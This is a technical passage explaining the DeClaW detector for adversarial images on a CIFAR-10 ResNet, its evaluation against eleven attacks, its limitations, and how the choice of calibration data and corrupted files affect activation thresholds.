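Adversarial alterations are often too small for a person to notice, but they can change many activations a little. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) presents DeClaW, a detector that looks for these changes in the tails of one layer's activations. The layer, in a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, has 640 channels of 8 by 8 positions, or 40,960 values per image.

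DeClaW standardizes each value by the mean and standard deviation of its channel. It counts and sums the values more than one standard deviation above or below the mean, and compares their histogram with that of normal images. These and other statistics give 176 features, which a small second network uses to classify the image as normal or as the product of a particular kind of attack.

DeClaW uses more of the tails than XOOD does. If the standardized values were Gaussian, about 13,000 of the 40,960 would lie beyond one standard deviation, so the counts depend little on the single largest value. Some of the 176 features are called "extreme value features", but they only mark whether another feature falls in the top or bottom 10% of its range on normal images. DeClaW does not fit an extreme value distribution.

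Manohar-Alers and colleagues used 11 attacks with the default settings of a public toolkit:

- Five follow the network's gradient to find a harmful change: the fast gradient method, the basic iterative method, PGD and two versions of Auto-PGD.
- Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and NewtonFool search for small changes that alter the prediction.
- The Square attack changes square patches and does not need the gradient.
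- A spatial attack moves or turns the image.
- The Wasserstein attack shifts brightness between nearby pixels.

On CIFAR-10, DeClaW caught 96% of the attacked images and accepted 93% of the normal ones. On CIFAR-100, without further tuning, it caught 88% and accepted 79%. DeClaW could not reliably distinguish all 11 attacks, so Manohar-Alers and colleagues merged similar ones into six groups, one of which contains six attacks. The second network then identified the correct group about 93% of the time.

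The second network was trained on the same 11 attacks it was tested on, so these results do not show how well it would detect a new one. Where attacks are rare, a detector that rejects 7% of normal images would raise mostly false alarms. Testing a detector only against attackers who are unaware of it generally overstates its performance. Manohar-Alers and colleagues acknowledge that DeClaW still needs a test against attackers who know about it, and suggest that companies could keep it secret. SPADE has a mathematical guarantee, but only for alterations too small to matter in practice.

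Large penultimate activations are a less dependable sign of an attack. On a simple fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that adding the CEA excess to softmax confidence raised the AUROC on attacked images from 11.0% to 39.0%, still worse than guessing. The gain on a ResNet-32 was much larger, so the effect depends heavily on the network.

### The choice of normal data

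Every threshold depends on the images an engineer uses to set it. Suppose the layer maxima of photographs from an old camera follow a Gumbel distribution, and a threshold flags 5% of them. A new camera with more contrast raises the maxima by one unit of the distribution's scale parameter. The table compares three ways to set the threshold, for anomalies whose maxima are typically 2 such units higher than those of normal images from the same camera.

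| Threshold set on | Normal images flagged, old camera | Normal images flagged, new camera | Anomalies caught, old camera | Anomalies caught, new camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera only | 5% | 13% | 32% | 64% |
| Equal mixture of both | 2.7% | 7.3% | 19% | 43% |
| Each camera separately | 5% | 5% | 32% | 32% |

Setting the threshold on a mixture of images from both cameras restores the average false-alarm rate to 5%, but the detector then misses more anomalies from the old camera. The more varied normal data widens the normal range to include values that are unusual for one camera but ordinary for the other. Separate thresholds avoid this problem, but the engineer needs enough normal images from each camera and must know which camera took each new image. Larger images need the same kind of recalibration.

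CEA's gain was smaller on records from many hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that varied training data may make a network less overconfident. But a wider normal range would also raise the threshold and reduce the gain, so their comparison does not separate the two explanations.

Setting a separate range for each class can also narrow the range, but it leaves a much smaller sample for each threshold and may not improve detection. Guglielmo and Masana gave each ImageNet class its own set of typical activation values, used the predicted class to choose among them, and found no improvement in detection. Their method replaces activations rather than setting thresholds, so this is only indirect evidence for detectors built on extremes.

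A few bad images in the calibration set can distort the threshold more than ordinary variation among normal images does. If the largest activation is about 4 for normal images but 40 for one corrupted file, a threshold set at the overall maximum would miss an anomaly with an activation of 15. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore use a high percentile of the activations instead of the maximum.

A percentile protects against a few stray activations, but not necessarily against one image that produces several of them. In the earlier example with 5,000 validation images, only about three activations lie above the percentile that CEA uses, so one corrupted file with four or more outsized activations is enough to raise the threshold to the level of those activations. Taking the largest activation of each image and then a percentile across images would count the file only once. At the 99th percentile,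 50 of the 5,000 images lie above the threshold, so one bad file hardly moves it, but the detector also flags about 1% of normal images. Lowering that rate requires more clean images or a fitted tail, and the same corrupted file can distort the fit.
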